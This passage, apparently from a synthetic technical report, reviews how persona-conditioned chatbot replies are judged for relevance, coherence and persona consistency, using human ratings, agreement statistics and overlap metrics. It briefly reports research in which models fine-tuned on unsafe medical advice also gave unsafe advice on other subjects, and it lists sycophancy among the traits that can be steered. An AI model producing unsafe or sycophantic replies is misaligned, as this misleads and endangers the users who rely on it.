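# Judging whether persona-conditioned chatbot replies stay on topic, coherent and faithful to their context

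## What a persona-conditioned reply is and how it can fail

A persona-conditioned chatbot is a program that holds written conversations as a particular character, such as a shy computer scientist who builds model spaceships, or in a particular manner, such as humorous, flattering or gloomy. Such chatbots now mostly run on large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Besides fitting its persona, a reply should answer the other speaker, make sense, and agree with what has already come up in the conversation. Researchers have checked for these qualities by asking people, by comparing the reply with one that a person wrote, and lately by asking another language model, but they have not always meant the same thing by them.

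### Persona facts and traits

Chatbots of the mid-2010s learned from the conversations of many different people, so their replies averaged those speakers and showed no settled personality. To address this, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, gave the chatbot a profile made up of a few plain sentences about the character it was to play. Each sentence, such as "I have two dogs", is a persona fact, which a reply can use, ignore or contradict.

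Recent work often uses "persona" in a different sense. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a few words can describe, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". This kind of persona is a trait, a manner or disposition that shows in how a reply is worded and sometimes in what it says. One sentence can flatly contradict a fact such as "I have two dogs", but traits come in degrees, so a reply can only be more or less gloomy, and it takes many replies to establish a pattern. Facts and traits can also overlap. One of the 2018 profiles includes "I am very shy", and a chatbot could repeat that fact faithfully while sounding talkative and outgoing.

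In this report, the persona always belongs to the chatbot. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, call this role-playing and distinguish it from personalization, in which the persona describes the user and the model adapts its answers to that user.

### Prompting, training and steering

The simplest way to give a model a persona is to write it into the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies. Tseng and colleagues found this to be the main approach in role-playing research. *PersoBench* (Afzoon, Jamali and colleagues, 2024) used a typical template that explains the task, lists the participants' personas, reproduces the conversation so far and asks for a personalized reply. Prompts for a trait usually give an instruction, such as to use jokes and puns. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the model keeps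 the persona only while it is in the prompt.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A developer trains a finished model further on examples whose answers show the persona, and the model then shows it without any instruction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this character training. Zhang and colleagues had earlier combined training with a written persona. They trained models on conversations with the profile attached, and the models could then take up profiles that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning can also change answers on subjects the examples don't cover. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe medical advice, the models began to give unsafe answers about do-it-yourself jobs too, so a test limited to medical questions would have missed part of the change.

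Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone and intervenes while the model is writing. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of the network represents each token by a long list of numbers, its activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to them:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activations for one token at one layer, $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $h'$ is the activations passed on to the rest of the network. To find $v$, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, collected replies to the same questions under prompts that call for the trait and under neutral prompts, averaged the activations in each set, and subtracted the neutral average from the trait average. Five pairs of prompts and twenty questions gave them 200 replies per trait. A positive $\alpha$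 strengthens the trait, a negative one weakens it, and a large one in either direction can damage the text. Steering and prompting change the activations differently. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt shifts the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas the usual steering method applies the same shift at every token. Evidence about prompted personas therefore may not hold for steered ones.

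### The PersonaChat data

Many studies of persona facts use PersonaChat, a collection of conversations that Zhang and colleagues published along with their models. They paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write 1,155 personas, each of at least five short sentences. They then paired workers at random, gave each a persona that the partner could not see, and asked the two to chat naturally and get to know each other. The workers produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 messages, none longer than fifteen words. In one dialogue, a character with four children mentions that the family is about to watch *Game of Thrones*. The partner, whose persona likes Cheetos, mentions them only after the conversation turns to popcorn.

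The researchers worried that speakers would copy their profiles, which would make the data too easy because a machine could match words and ignore meaning. Their software rejected messages that copied a profile sentence. They also had other workers write a second version of every persona in different words, so that "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

PersonaChat conversations are unusual because two strangers are introducing themselves, which makes talking about oneself far more natural than it would be in, say, a request for help with a tax form. Even so, workers in an early trial talked about their own personas too much, so the researchers added an instruction to both ask and answer questions. Most messages in the finished data do not restate the persona. In *A Model-Agnostic Data Manipulation Method for Persona-based Dialogue Generation*, Cao, Bi and colleagues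 (2022) ran a classifier over 65,719 training examples to find replies that clearly imply one of the speaker's persona sentences. They found 26,693 matching pairs, so at least 59% of the replies implied none of them by this rather strict test.

### Six replies to one question

A reply has to fit its context, which includes the conversation so far, the persona, and any facts the chatbot has received. Relevance means that the reply addresses the other speaker's last message and the current topic. Coherence, in the basic sense, means that the reply makes sense in itself and follows from the conversation. Faithfulness means that it agrees with the context and invents nothing that conflicts with it. Persona consistency, or agreement with the persona, is part of faithfulness.

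An invented example shows how a reply can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A chatbot plays a character with three persona facts: "I have two dogs", "I work nights in a bakery" and "I never learned to swim". The character's trait is dry, gloomy humour. The other speaker has said that they sold their car last month and have just moved to a seaside town. They now ask what to do with their first free Saturday.

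| Kind of reply | Reply | Answers the question | Makes sense in itself | Agrees with the persona facts | Agrees with the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, in character | "Walk along the beach at dawn. My dogs drag me out after every night shift, and only the gulls are up to judge you." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Good, out of character | "Walk along the beach in the morning, then have lunch in town and look round the shops." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
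| Off topic | "We bake about four hundred loaves a night, and most of them are rye." | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Incoherent | "Spend Saturday on the beach, because the beach is only there on Sundays, so the walk is already lunch." | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Contradicts the persona | "Go for a swim in the sea. I swim a mile every morning and it sets me up for the day." | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Contradicts the conversation | "Get in your car and follow the coast road until you find a quiet beach." | yes | yes | yes | no |

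The remark about the loaves fits the persona but is useless as an answer. It is also an example of persona overuse, where a reply brings in persona facts that the conversation gives no reason to mention. The advice to take the car seems sensible to anyone who hasn't read the earlier messages, so a judge who sees only the persona and the reply will pass it. The suggestion of a walk and lunch is a fine answer, and would disappoint only a judge who wanted the reply to sound like the baker.

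### What "coherence" has meant

Published instructions to annotators don't separate these qualities as clearly. Cao and colleagues asked five professional annotators to score "dialogue coherence" from 1 to 3. An irrelevant reply gets 1. A reply gets 2 if it has very limited relevance, merely paraphrases the last message, or would fit almost anywhere. The description of a 3 is word for word the same as that of the top fluency score, and requires text that is long and informative, or of medium length and free of grammatical errors. This looks like a copying error, but the annotators were given these instructions. Under these rules, "coherence" is mostly relevance. The advice to take the car could score a 3, and arguably so could the nonsense about Sundays, since it is grammatical and on topic.

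Cho, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Personalized Dialogue Generator with Implicit User Persona Detection*, gave six annotators a scale from 0 to 2 called "coherence". A reply unrelated to the context gets 0, a reply that mentions something related but is not coherent gets 1, and a reply that is coherent and not generic gets 2. On this scale, the nonsense about Sundays gets a 1. The advice to take the car probably does too, because the general definition above the scale is about whether the reply is consistent with the context. A coherent but generic reply fits none of the three scores.

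Persona consistency scores have the same problem. Cao and colleagues gave a reply 1 if it reflected at least one persona sentence and 0 if it reflected none. Their examples of a 0 include both a harmless question about films and a false statement about the character's birthplace. On that scale, the walk-and-lunch reply and the swimming reply both get 0, while the loaves reply gets 1. A low average could therefore come from a chatbot that keeps contradicting itself or from one that does not talk about itself much.

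Other papers define these terms differently. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), a survey, cites a study that used "consistency" to mean that a reply was fluent and grammatical. In *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), "local coherence" has the same definition as relevance. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) defines coherence as a meaningful continuation of the dialogue, including agreement with the speaker's earlier replies in both logic and style, so a chatbot that turned humorous halfway through a conversation might lose points for the humour alone. Definitions also vary in steering research. Izawa and colleagues' "coherency" score covers clarity, lack of confusion and the absence of invented facts, so it includes part of faithfulness. Mukherjee and colleagues exclude only "degenerate" replies, meaning nonsensical, incoherent or severely repetitive ones,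 so the loaves example would pass.

Which system scores as more coherent can depend on how coherence is defined. Afzoon and colleagues scored models from 2024 on two automatic measures of coherence. One estimates whether each reply follows logically from the message before it, and the other estimates whether the reply flows naturally in the dialogue. On one dataset of short queries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o Mini on logic (0.49 to 0.40) but lower on flow (0.90 to 0.96).

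### Ratings, comparisons and agreement

A judge using a rating scale gives each reply or conversation a number. Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate consistency from 1 to 5, and gave "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" as an example that should lower the score. A trait score measures how strongly a reply shows the intended trait. It now often comes from an LLM judge, a large language model that researchers prompt to score or compare replies.

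In a side-by-side comparison, the judge picks the better of two replies or conversations. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Other methods judge a new reply against a reference reply that a person or another system wrote for the same context.

Researchers usually defend an automatic method by citing its correlation with human judgment, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the method's scores rise and fall with people's scores for the same replies. A high correlation supports the method only if the people judged the right quality and did so reliably.

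To check whether two judges agree by more than luck, researchers use chance-corrected agreement, most often Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each score. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high. Cao and colleagues report that at least three of their five annotators agreed on persona consistency in 100% of cases, but with five annotators and only two possible scores, at least three must always agree.

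### Why a changed reply is not yet a worse one

The main difficulty, whatever the scale, is that a trait is meant to change the reply. Suppose a neutral chatbot suggests a walk and lunch, and a gloomy one suggests staying in because it will only rain. The replies differ in content as well as tone, and the gloomy one may be what the developer wanted. Izawa and colleagues instruct the model to recommend giving up early in one prompt for a defeatist character, and to put being funny above conveying information efficiently in one prompt for humour. Another of their traits, hallucination, conflicts with the coherency score by definition, because the trait consists of making up facts and the score is reduced for made-up facts. A difference from a neutral reply is therefore not in itself a fault, though it can hide one, as when a joke replaces the answer. To tell these cases apart, a judge needs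 to know which changes the trait calls for and to check separately whether the other speaker got an answer.

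## Human ratings with the persona switched on and off

The most direct way to find out what a chatbot loses when it is given a persona is to have people talk to it with and without one, then answer the same questions each time. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) did this with five chatbots in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. Their main aim was to make human ratings of open-ended chat dependable. The organisers of ConvAI2, a 2018 competition that used the PersonaChat data, had tried rating live conversations but discarded the results because many of the chats were senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions.

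### Collecting ratings that repeat

Ji and colleagues recruited crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker talked to six chatbots, sending each at least ten messages, and after every conversation rated seven statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Five statements were favorable: the conversation was interesting, it was fun, and the chatbot was consistent, wrote fluent English and stayed on topic. The other two described faults, that the chatbot was obviously a machine and that it kept repeating itself. No statement covered whether the chatbot kept to its persona.

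Some people give 80 to anything tolerable and others rarely go above 50. To remove such differences, the researchers standardised each worker's scores:

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

Here $x$ is a score, $m$ is the average of all the scores that worker gave, and $s$ is their standard deviation. A $z$ of 0 is average for that worker, and a $z$ of 1 is one standard deviation above that average. The researchers reversed the scores for the two faults, so that higher is always better, and averaged all seven scores into an overall score.

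One of the six chatbots was deliberately broken. It answered with random lines from other conversations, with some words in each line swapped for words from yet another conversation, which produced replies such as "I have broken have a job." The researchers tested whether each worker had scored this chatbot significantly below the other five, and dropped the workers who had not. In the first run 173 of 249 workers passed, and in the second 139 of 248. This test identifies workers who give everything a high score, who would pass the more common check of including a few conversations of known high quality. It is still coarse, because the broken chatbot fails on grammar as well as relevance, so a worker who notices only bad grammar will pass.

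When two workers who had passed rated the same set of chatbots, their scores most often correlated at between 0.6 and 0.7, while the correlations for workers who had failed were close to random. Ji and colleagues argue that moderate agreement between individuals is enough, since random errors cancel out when many ratings are averaged. They tested this by running the whole experiment again. Across ten chatbots (the five models, each with and without a persona), the overall scores from the two runs correlated at r = 0.969 and the on-topic scores at 0.951. The weakest correlation was 0.646, for whether the chatbot was obviously a machine. A run cost no more than $250.

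A correlation this high is easier to reach when the chatbots range from fairly good to very poor, as these did, and it doesn't guarantee that small differences will repeat. The chatbot with the best overall score lost 0.22 points when the persona was added in the first run, but only 0.03 in the second.

### The cost in staying on topic

The on-topic scores are clearer. Each persona had about five sentences, as in PersonaChat. In the first two runs, the workers chose what to talk about. The table gives each model's score without the persona, then with it.

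| Model | Free topic, first run | Free topic, second run | Topic taken from the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 0.964 → 0.404 | 0.922 → 0.474 | 1.011 → 0.527 |
| Poly-encoder | 0.994 → 0.320 | 0.822 → 0.496 | 0.820 → 0.423 |
| Key-value memory network | −0.066 → −0.114 | 0.043 → −0.200 | 0.061 → −0.068 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.401 → 0.025 | 0.656 → −0.226 | 0.295 → 0.000 |
| LSTM | −0.407 → −0.455 | −0.346 → −0.352 | −0.393 → −0.343 |

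All five scores fell in both runs, though the LSTM's fall of 0.006 in the second is negligible. Each score is based on roughly 100 workers, and standardised ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, so the standard error of a difference is about 0.14. By this rough estimate, the falls for the bi-encoder, the poly-encoder and the sequence-to-sequence model are well beyond what chance would explain. The memory network's fall may be due to chance, and the LSTM was already so bad at staying on topic that its score had little room to fall.

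With the persona on, the chatbots went off topic more often but wrote about as fluently as before. In the first run, average ratings fell by 0.34 for staying on topic, 0.13 for being interesting and 0.03 for fluency. A judge who rated only fluency would have missed nearly all of the decline.

In the free-topic runs, the persona could get in the way when it didn't match the worker's topic, for example when the worker wanted to talk about books and the persona was about dogs and basketball. Ji and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, in which the worker had to talk about a sentence from the chatbot's own persona. Only the version with a persona received that sentence, which gave it an advantage. Even so, adding the persona lowered the on-topic score for four of the five models and raised it slightly for the LSTM, with an average drop of 0.25 across all five. A mismatch between persona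 and topic may therefore explain part of the lower scores in the free-topic runs, but not all.

The experiment doesn't show why this happened. The chatbots may have overused the persona, since even when one persona sentence is the topic, they can drift to about four others. Or the extra text may have confused weak models. The ratings can't separate these explanations because workers scored whole conversations and didn't mark which replies went astray. The ratings also don't separate relevance from consistency very well. Across the ten chatbots, the scores for "consistent" and "stays on topic" correlated at 0.969 in the first run, which suggests that workers understood the two questions in much the same way.

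For these five models, the loss of relevance was real and in three cases large, but it is weak evidence about current chatbots. The designs date from 1997 to 2019, and the bi-encoder and poly-encoder pick the best match from a stock of existing sentences instead of composing a reply. A persona about dogs may well tilt that choice towards sentences about dogs. A current language model composes its reply and can follow an instruction to mention the dogs only when they are relevant. The experiment also tested only persona facts, so it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot becomes gloomy or flippant.

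### Automatic measures against the same ratings

Ji and colleagues also used their ratings to check automatic measures, which would be far cheaper than crowdworkers. The measures that count the words a reply shares with a reference reply all correlated negatively with the human scores (−0.883 for BLEU-4, −0.799 for ROUGE-L and −0.321 for METEOR). Choosing a chatbot by BLEU-4 would therefore have tended to favour one that people rated poorly.

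Measures that need no reference reply did better, but not at judging whether a chatbot stays on topic. FED, which uses a language model to estimate how likely a conversation is to draw a comment such as "Stop changing the topic so much", correlated at 0.590 with the overall human score but at only 0.046 with the on-topic score. One component of USR, another measure, correlated with the on-topic score at 0.746 and a second component at −0.754, so using one or the other would lead to opposite conclusions about whether a persona had pulled a chatbot off topic. These correlations rest on at most ten chatbots, so a figure of 0.746 is compatible with a true correlation of anything from about 0.2 to 0.9.

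### Pushing replies back towards the last message

If a persona draws replies away from the conversation, one remedy is to make them follow the other speaker's last message more closely. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) had already tested this with a chatbot trained on PersonaChat. The chatbot had a persona throughout, while the experiment varied how closely its replies followed the last message. The 28 configurations tested also varied repetition, the use of rare words and the number of questions. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each configuration after a six-turn chat, and the researchers adjusted the scores statistically for harsh and lenient raters.

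The chatbot composed its replies word by word. To make a reply more related to the last message, See and colleagues gave each possible next word $w$ a bonus for being close in meaning to that message, $\ell$:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w) + \lambda \cos(w, \ell)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability the model gives the word, $\cos(w, \ell)$ is the similarity between numerical representations of the word and the message, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. When asked "Do you go get coffee often", the chatbot with no bonus replied "I do, when I am not playing the piano." With a weight of 5, it replied "I do, usually at starbucks." With a weight of 11, it listed drinks, and with a weight of −10, which favours unrelated words, it replied "I am a musician."

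The table gives the results for the five weights that people rated. The three middle columns use scales from 1 to 4. For the last column, workers picked the chatbot's persona from two options, so guessing would give 50%.

| Weight | Measured similarity to the last message | Paid attention | Made sense | Enjoyable to talk to | Workers who identified the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.73 | 3.12 | 2.45 | 91% |
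| 0 | 0.14 | 3.21 | 3.70 | 2.97 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 3.13 | 3.41 | 2.83 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.90 | 3.12 | 2.42 | 75% |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.49 | 2.63 | 2.06 | 62% |

No setting was rated better than leaving the replies unadjusted. This surprised the researchers, who had looked through 100 examples beforehand and judged that a weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. Crowdworkers rated the chatbot a slightly worse listener at that weight. See and colleagues attribute this to the more responsive chatbot taking more risks and using rarer words, so that its replies made sense less often. They suspect that crowdworkers are more bothered than researchers by slightly nonsensical replies and less bothered by bland, unrelated ones.

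That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that people are indifferent to relevance. When the weight was −10 and the replies became less related to the message, the score for paying attention fell by almost half a point. The problem is more likely the bonus itself, which rewards words similar in meaning to the message whether or not they answer it. For example, a list of drinks is very close in meaning to a question about coffee but doesn't answer it.

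The last column shows that workers identified the persona most often when the replies were least related to their own messages, and least often when the replies were most related. See and colleagues do not discuss this tension. For example, "I am a musician" reveals the persona but ignores the question about coffee. The figures at weights of 10 and 13 are harder to interpret because the text was often nonsense, which would also hide a persona. Still, a test that rewards a chatbot for having a recognisable persona could favour one that keeps talking about itself.

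Answers to the question about paying attention also reflected other faults. When See and colleagues stopped their standard chatbot from repeating itself, its score on this question rose from 2.47 to 3.10, a bigger change than any positive weight up to 10 produced. The replies had also become a little more related to the last message, but raters evidently took repetition itself as a sign that the chatbot wasn't listening.

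Researchers and crowdworkers may differ more generally. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compared how chatbot developers, students and professional annotators judged the same conversations. The developers tended to see larger differences between chatbots than the other two groups did. With only three developers, this is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to have a chatbot's makers rate it in place of its users.

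### When a side-by-side test finds more

See and colleagues also expected rarer, more specific words to make the chatbot more interesting. On the rating scale, the best setting scored only slightly higher than the same chatbot without the change (2.94 against 2.84). The researchers then showed other workers pairs of finished conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting. The setting that had scored 2.94 won 75.5% of the time, and one with still rarer words won 84.1%. Each comparison drew on about 300 judgments, after the researchers removed careless workers by checking their choices between human speakers and the chatbot. The average kappa was 0.6.

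See and colleagues offer two reasons why the scale missed this. People differ widely in what they call interesting, which makes their scores hard to compare. Workers may also have been rating the task rather than the chatbot, since exchanging hobbies with a stranger can only be so interesting. Asking workers to choose between two speakers avoids both problems.

The larger number of judgments may also have helped. Winning on one quality can hide a loss on another. The setting that won 84.1% of the comparisons had a makes-sense score of 3.41, down from 3.58, and a developer who ran only the side-by-side test would have seen a clear improvement and missed that drop.

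### Marking errors turn by turn

In ABC-Eval, a method proposed in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), raters mark every reply in a conversation yes or no for each of sixteen specific behaviours. This shows which reply went wrong, which a rating or a choice does not. The four behaviours that matter most here are ignoring what the user just said, interrupting the topic with unrelated information, contradicting something the chatbot said earlier, and contradicting or misremembering something the user said. Telling a user to take the car they have just sold would count as the last of these.

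In an early pilot, raters had to watch for four to nine behaviours at once and often disagreed about such labels. Their agreement was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can be read like kappa. The researchers then split the job into small tasks with one to four labels each, and alpha rose to 0.49. Part of that rise came from a change of raters, but alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50 among only the raters with graduate education. For the final version, raters practised on three specially written conversations with explanations of their mistakes, and had to get the third nearly right. Few Mechanical Turk workers passed, so the researchers hired experienced annotators through the company SurgeHQ at twice the hourly rate.

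These annotators marked 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, and also rated them in the usual ways. Finch and colleagues conclude that most of the yes/no labels gave better agreement than most of the ratings and side-by-side choices. They show this in a chart, but figures they published later allow a closer comparison. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, report how often two annotators gave 1,634 replies the same mark. For two raters and a yes/no label, alpha is approximately

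$$\alpha \approx 1 - \frac{1 - a}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $a$ is the share of replies on which the raters agree and $p$ is the share of all marks that are "yes". For irrelevant replies $a$ is 0.854 and $p$ is 0.16, which gives an alpha of 0.46. The table sets the results of this calculation beside the alphas that Finch and colleagues give in their comparison of rater groups, for annotators from the same company judging whole conversations from the same collection.

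| Quality | Rating from 1 to 5 | Side-by-side choice | Yes/no mark on each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.57 (ignores the user), 0.46 (irrelevant) |
| Consistency | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.41 (contradicts itself), 0.43 (contradicts the user) |

For relevance, marking errors produces clearly higher agreement than giving an overall rating. For consistency, the gain is small, and the side-by-side choice produced higher agreement than either, though that column is based on only 54 pairs of conversations. None of these values is high. Annotators agreed on 93.1% of replies when looking for self-contradictions, but alpha was only 0.41 because contradictions were rare. When one annotator marked a reply as self-contradictory, the other did so less than half the time. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same effect for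 yes/no labels.

The labels were also better for distinguishing chatbots on consistency. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the self-contradiction label showed significant differences in five of the six pairs of chatbots, compared with two for the consistency rating of whole conversations and one for the side-by-side choice. The labels had no such advantage on relevance, where "ignores" and "irrelevant" each showed significant differences in two pairs, the same as the overall rating. The weak result for side-by-side choices contrasts with See and colleagues' result, but they had about 300 judgments for each pair.

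An annotator needed about 15 minutes per conversation for the detailed labels that Finch and colleagues finally recommended, compared with about 3 minutes for the overall ratings. But a developer can learn from the labels what went wrong and how often. In these conversations, about 10% of replies ignored the user, and 10% to 20%, depending on the chatbot, brought in something irrelevant.

Finch and colleagues' labels would suit a test that switches a persona on and off, though they did not run one. One of their sixteen labels is for replies in which the chatbot shares information about its own life. A reply with both this label and the "irrelevant" label roughly fits the meaning of persona overuse. Counting such replies with and without the persona could settle the question Ji and colleagues' scores left open. The scheme would need one more label, for replies that contradict a persona fact.

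### Role-play studies of 2025 and 2026

It is unknown whether personas still make current chatbots worse at staying on topic, as Ji and colleagues found. Recent studies with human raters cover related questions, but none repeats their test by having people rate the same model for staying on topic with and without its persona.

*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to this comparison, though it tested a fuller persona against a thinner one rather than a persona against none. Two raters compared replies from language models playing a character, with and without an added description of the character's personality, and on the whole preferred the replies with the description. A reply won only if both raters chose it, and they often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.415 on one task and 0.308 on the other. The result shows that people can prefer replies with more persona. It doesn't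 show that those replies stayed on topic, because the description also made them more vivid and expressive, and a rater might prefer a vivid reply even if it strays a little.

*Score Before You Speak* (2025) provides more direct evidence that relevance and persona need not conflict. Native speakers rated 100 replies from chatbots before and after a change in training, using separate scales from 1 to 3 for relevance to the conversation, which the study calls coherence, and for agreement with the persona. Relevance rose from 2.35 to 2.61 and persona consistency from 2.58 to 2.86. The persona scale also improves on the one Cao and colleagues used, because it gives 1 to a reply that contradicts the persona and 2 to one that merely leaves it out. However, a reply has to reflect the persona to earn a 3, so a good reply that has no reason to mention it still loses a point. The study shows that better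 training can improve both qualities together, but because the chatbots had a persona both before and after, it doesn't show whether removing the persona would have raised relevance further.

Other recent experiments include chatbots with no persona but measure different outcomes. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) randomly assigned 210 people to three kinds of chatbot, one without a persona, and asked about rapport and the experience of using it. In *From Personas to Talks* (2025), ten raters compared emotional-support conversations that a language model had written with and without persona traits, and judged qualities such as how useful the advice was and how much comfort it gave. A chatbot could do well on all of these and still go off topic. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) has a better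 design for this purpose, with a no-persona setting and messages to which no persona fact is relevant, but it measures persona overuse.

In recent work, agreement between raters varies with what they have to judge. Two researchers judging whether simulated users' messages fitted their personas reached a kappa of 0.68 in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). Three annotators in *PersonaLens* (2025) reached 0.75 to 0.82 on coherence, though there the persona described the user of an assistant. Both figures are well above those for the role-play preferences, perhaps because raters agree more easily on a defined quality than on which of two performances is better. For role-play as a whole, *DynSess* (2026) found, as Ji and colleagues did, that raters agreed more closely on each model's average score than on single samples. In *DynSess*, the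 raters' averages correlated at more than 0.8. A few dozen ratings may therefore separate a good role-playing model from a bad one, but detecting a modest loss of relevance between two versions of the same model would take many more.

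## Comparison with a reference reply

Collecting enough human ratings to detect a small loss of relevance is expensive, so researchers often compare a chatbot's reply with a reference reply instead. The reference may be the next message in a recorded conversation, a line from a novel or another chatbot's answer. Software can measure how similar the two replies are, or a judge can use the reference as a guide while scoring the new reply. A judge can also compare the two side by side and may prefer the new reply.

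### Measuring similarity

The best-known measures of word overlap, BLEU and ROUGE, come from machine translation and summarisation, where two good versions of a text tend to share many words. BLEU calculates the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares into one score, which it lowers if the reply is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L, a common form of ROUGE, uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between.

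Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, show how this goes wrong. Their reference reads "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", and the chatbot's reply is the same sentence with "No" in place of "Yes". Eight of the nine words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 8/9, or 88.9 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. BLEU counts the comma and the full stop as words, which makes eleven:

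$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{10}{11}\cdot\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{7}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.893$$

The reply scores 89.3 even though it contradicts the reference and hardly makes sense on its own. In another example, the reference is "I enjoy visiting Disney World annually." The chatbot replies "Yeah, we go there every year" and adds that it is a favourite trip. The reply means much the same as the reference but shares no words with it, so ROUGE-L is 0 and BLEU is 3.1.

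Embedding similarity is an attempt to compare meanings instead of words. A language model converts each reply into a list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Because "annually" and "every year" mean the same thing, this score should give the second reply credit that BLEU doesn't. It probably won't reflect the mistake in the first reply, since the "Yes" and "No" sentences have the same subject and differ by a single word. See and colleagues' bonus for similar words used the same kind of score and had a related weakness.

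Both kinds of score are limited because most messages have many good answers. Someone who asks what to do with a free Saturday in a seaside town could hear about the beach, the market or the ferry, but the reference contains only one of these. A persona increases the mismatch. If the reference is neutral, every joke and every mention of the character's dogs counts as text that the reference lacks, so the score partly measures how little of the persona comes through. This may be one reason overlap scores correlated negatively with human ratings in Ji and colleagues' experiment. Yet the scores are also rather insensitive to persona overuse, because a few stray words about dogs barely change them.

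### The LAPDOG re-examination

LAPDOG, a chatbot from 2023, uses short everyday stories to supplement persona profiles that are only a few sentences long. It searches a collection for stories that suit the persona and the conversation, and passes them to the model that writes the reply. Its developers trained it to raise BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1, a simpler measure of shared words. They reported that it beat the same model without stories on all three. Zhang and Traum reproduced this result with the original code, then examined how the code worked.

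They found that the code damaged the conversations. In one training example, a speaker asks "Do you like country music?" and the other answers that they can get into Taylor Swift. The code kept the answer but deleted the question. It also moved a line about working out from one speaker to the other. After such changes, even the human reference reply may not fit the conversation, so similarity to it is weak evidence that a chatbot's reply is good.

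The retrieved stories also caused problems. For a third-grade character who loves Disney World, LAPDOG retrieved a story about an adult whom Disney had hired for customer service. The story matches the persona's mentions of Disney World and Mickey Mouse but contradicts the character's age. In another conversation, the character had just claimed to be an electrician in Texas, and LAPDOG continued with "I'm a recluse and I build robots."

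Zhang and Traum retrained both systems on complete conversations and picked 20 test dialogues at random. The judges were two people and two language models, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1. For each dialogue, each judge received three unlabeled replies in shuffled order: one from LAPDOG, one from the model without stories and one from the person in the original conversation. The judges rated each reply from 1 to 5 and ranked the three.

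| Source of reply | F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Average rating (5 is best) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without stories | 17.23 | 8.03 | 19.75 | 2.71 | 2.16 |
| LAPDOG | 18.06 | 6.56 | 19.27 | 2.43 | 2.30 |
| Original speaker | – | – | – | 3.96 | 1.41 |

On undamaged conversations, LAPDOG kept a small lead only on F1. The judges clearly preferred the original speakers to both chatbots, but the difference between the chatbots may be due to chance.

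The judges' scores barely correlated with the overlap measures. Across the 40 chatbot replies, correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.57 between two judges, but only from 0.02 to 0.17 between a judge and an overlap measure. In 18 of the 21 statistical tests Zhang and Traum published, a judge agreed significantly better with another judge than with an overlap measure. The three exceptions all involved DeepSeek-R1's agreement with the second human annotator.

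Correlations of this size don't quite support Zhang and Traum's conclusion that people and language models align closely. The models mostly agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, agreeing with the second annotator significantly less than the first annotator did (0.31 against 0.56).

The study is small, and one of the two annotators was Traum. With 40 replies, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. The ratings also combined coherence, interest, staying on topic and persona consistency in a single number, so they can't show which of these qualities overlap misses. The result is still good evidence against using overlap to measure the general quality of single replies.

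### Showing the reference to the judge

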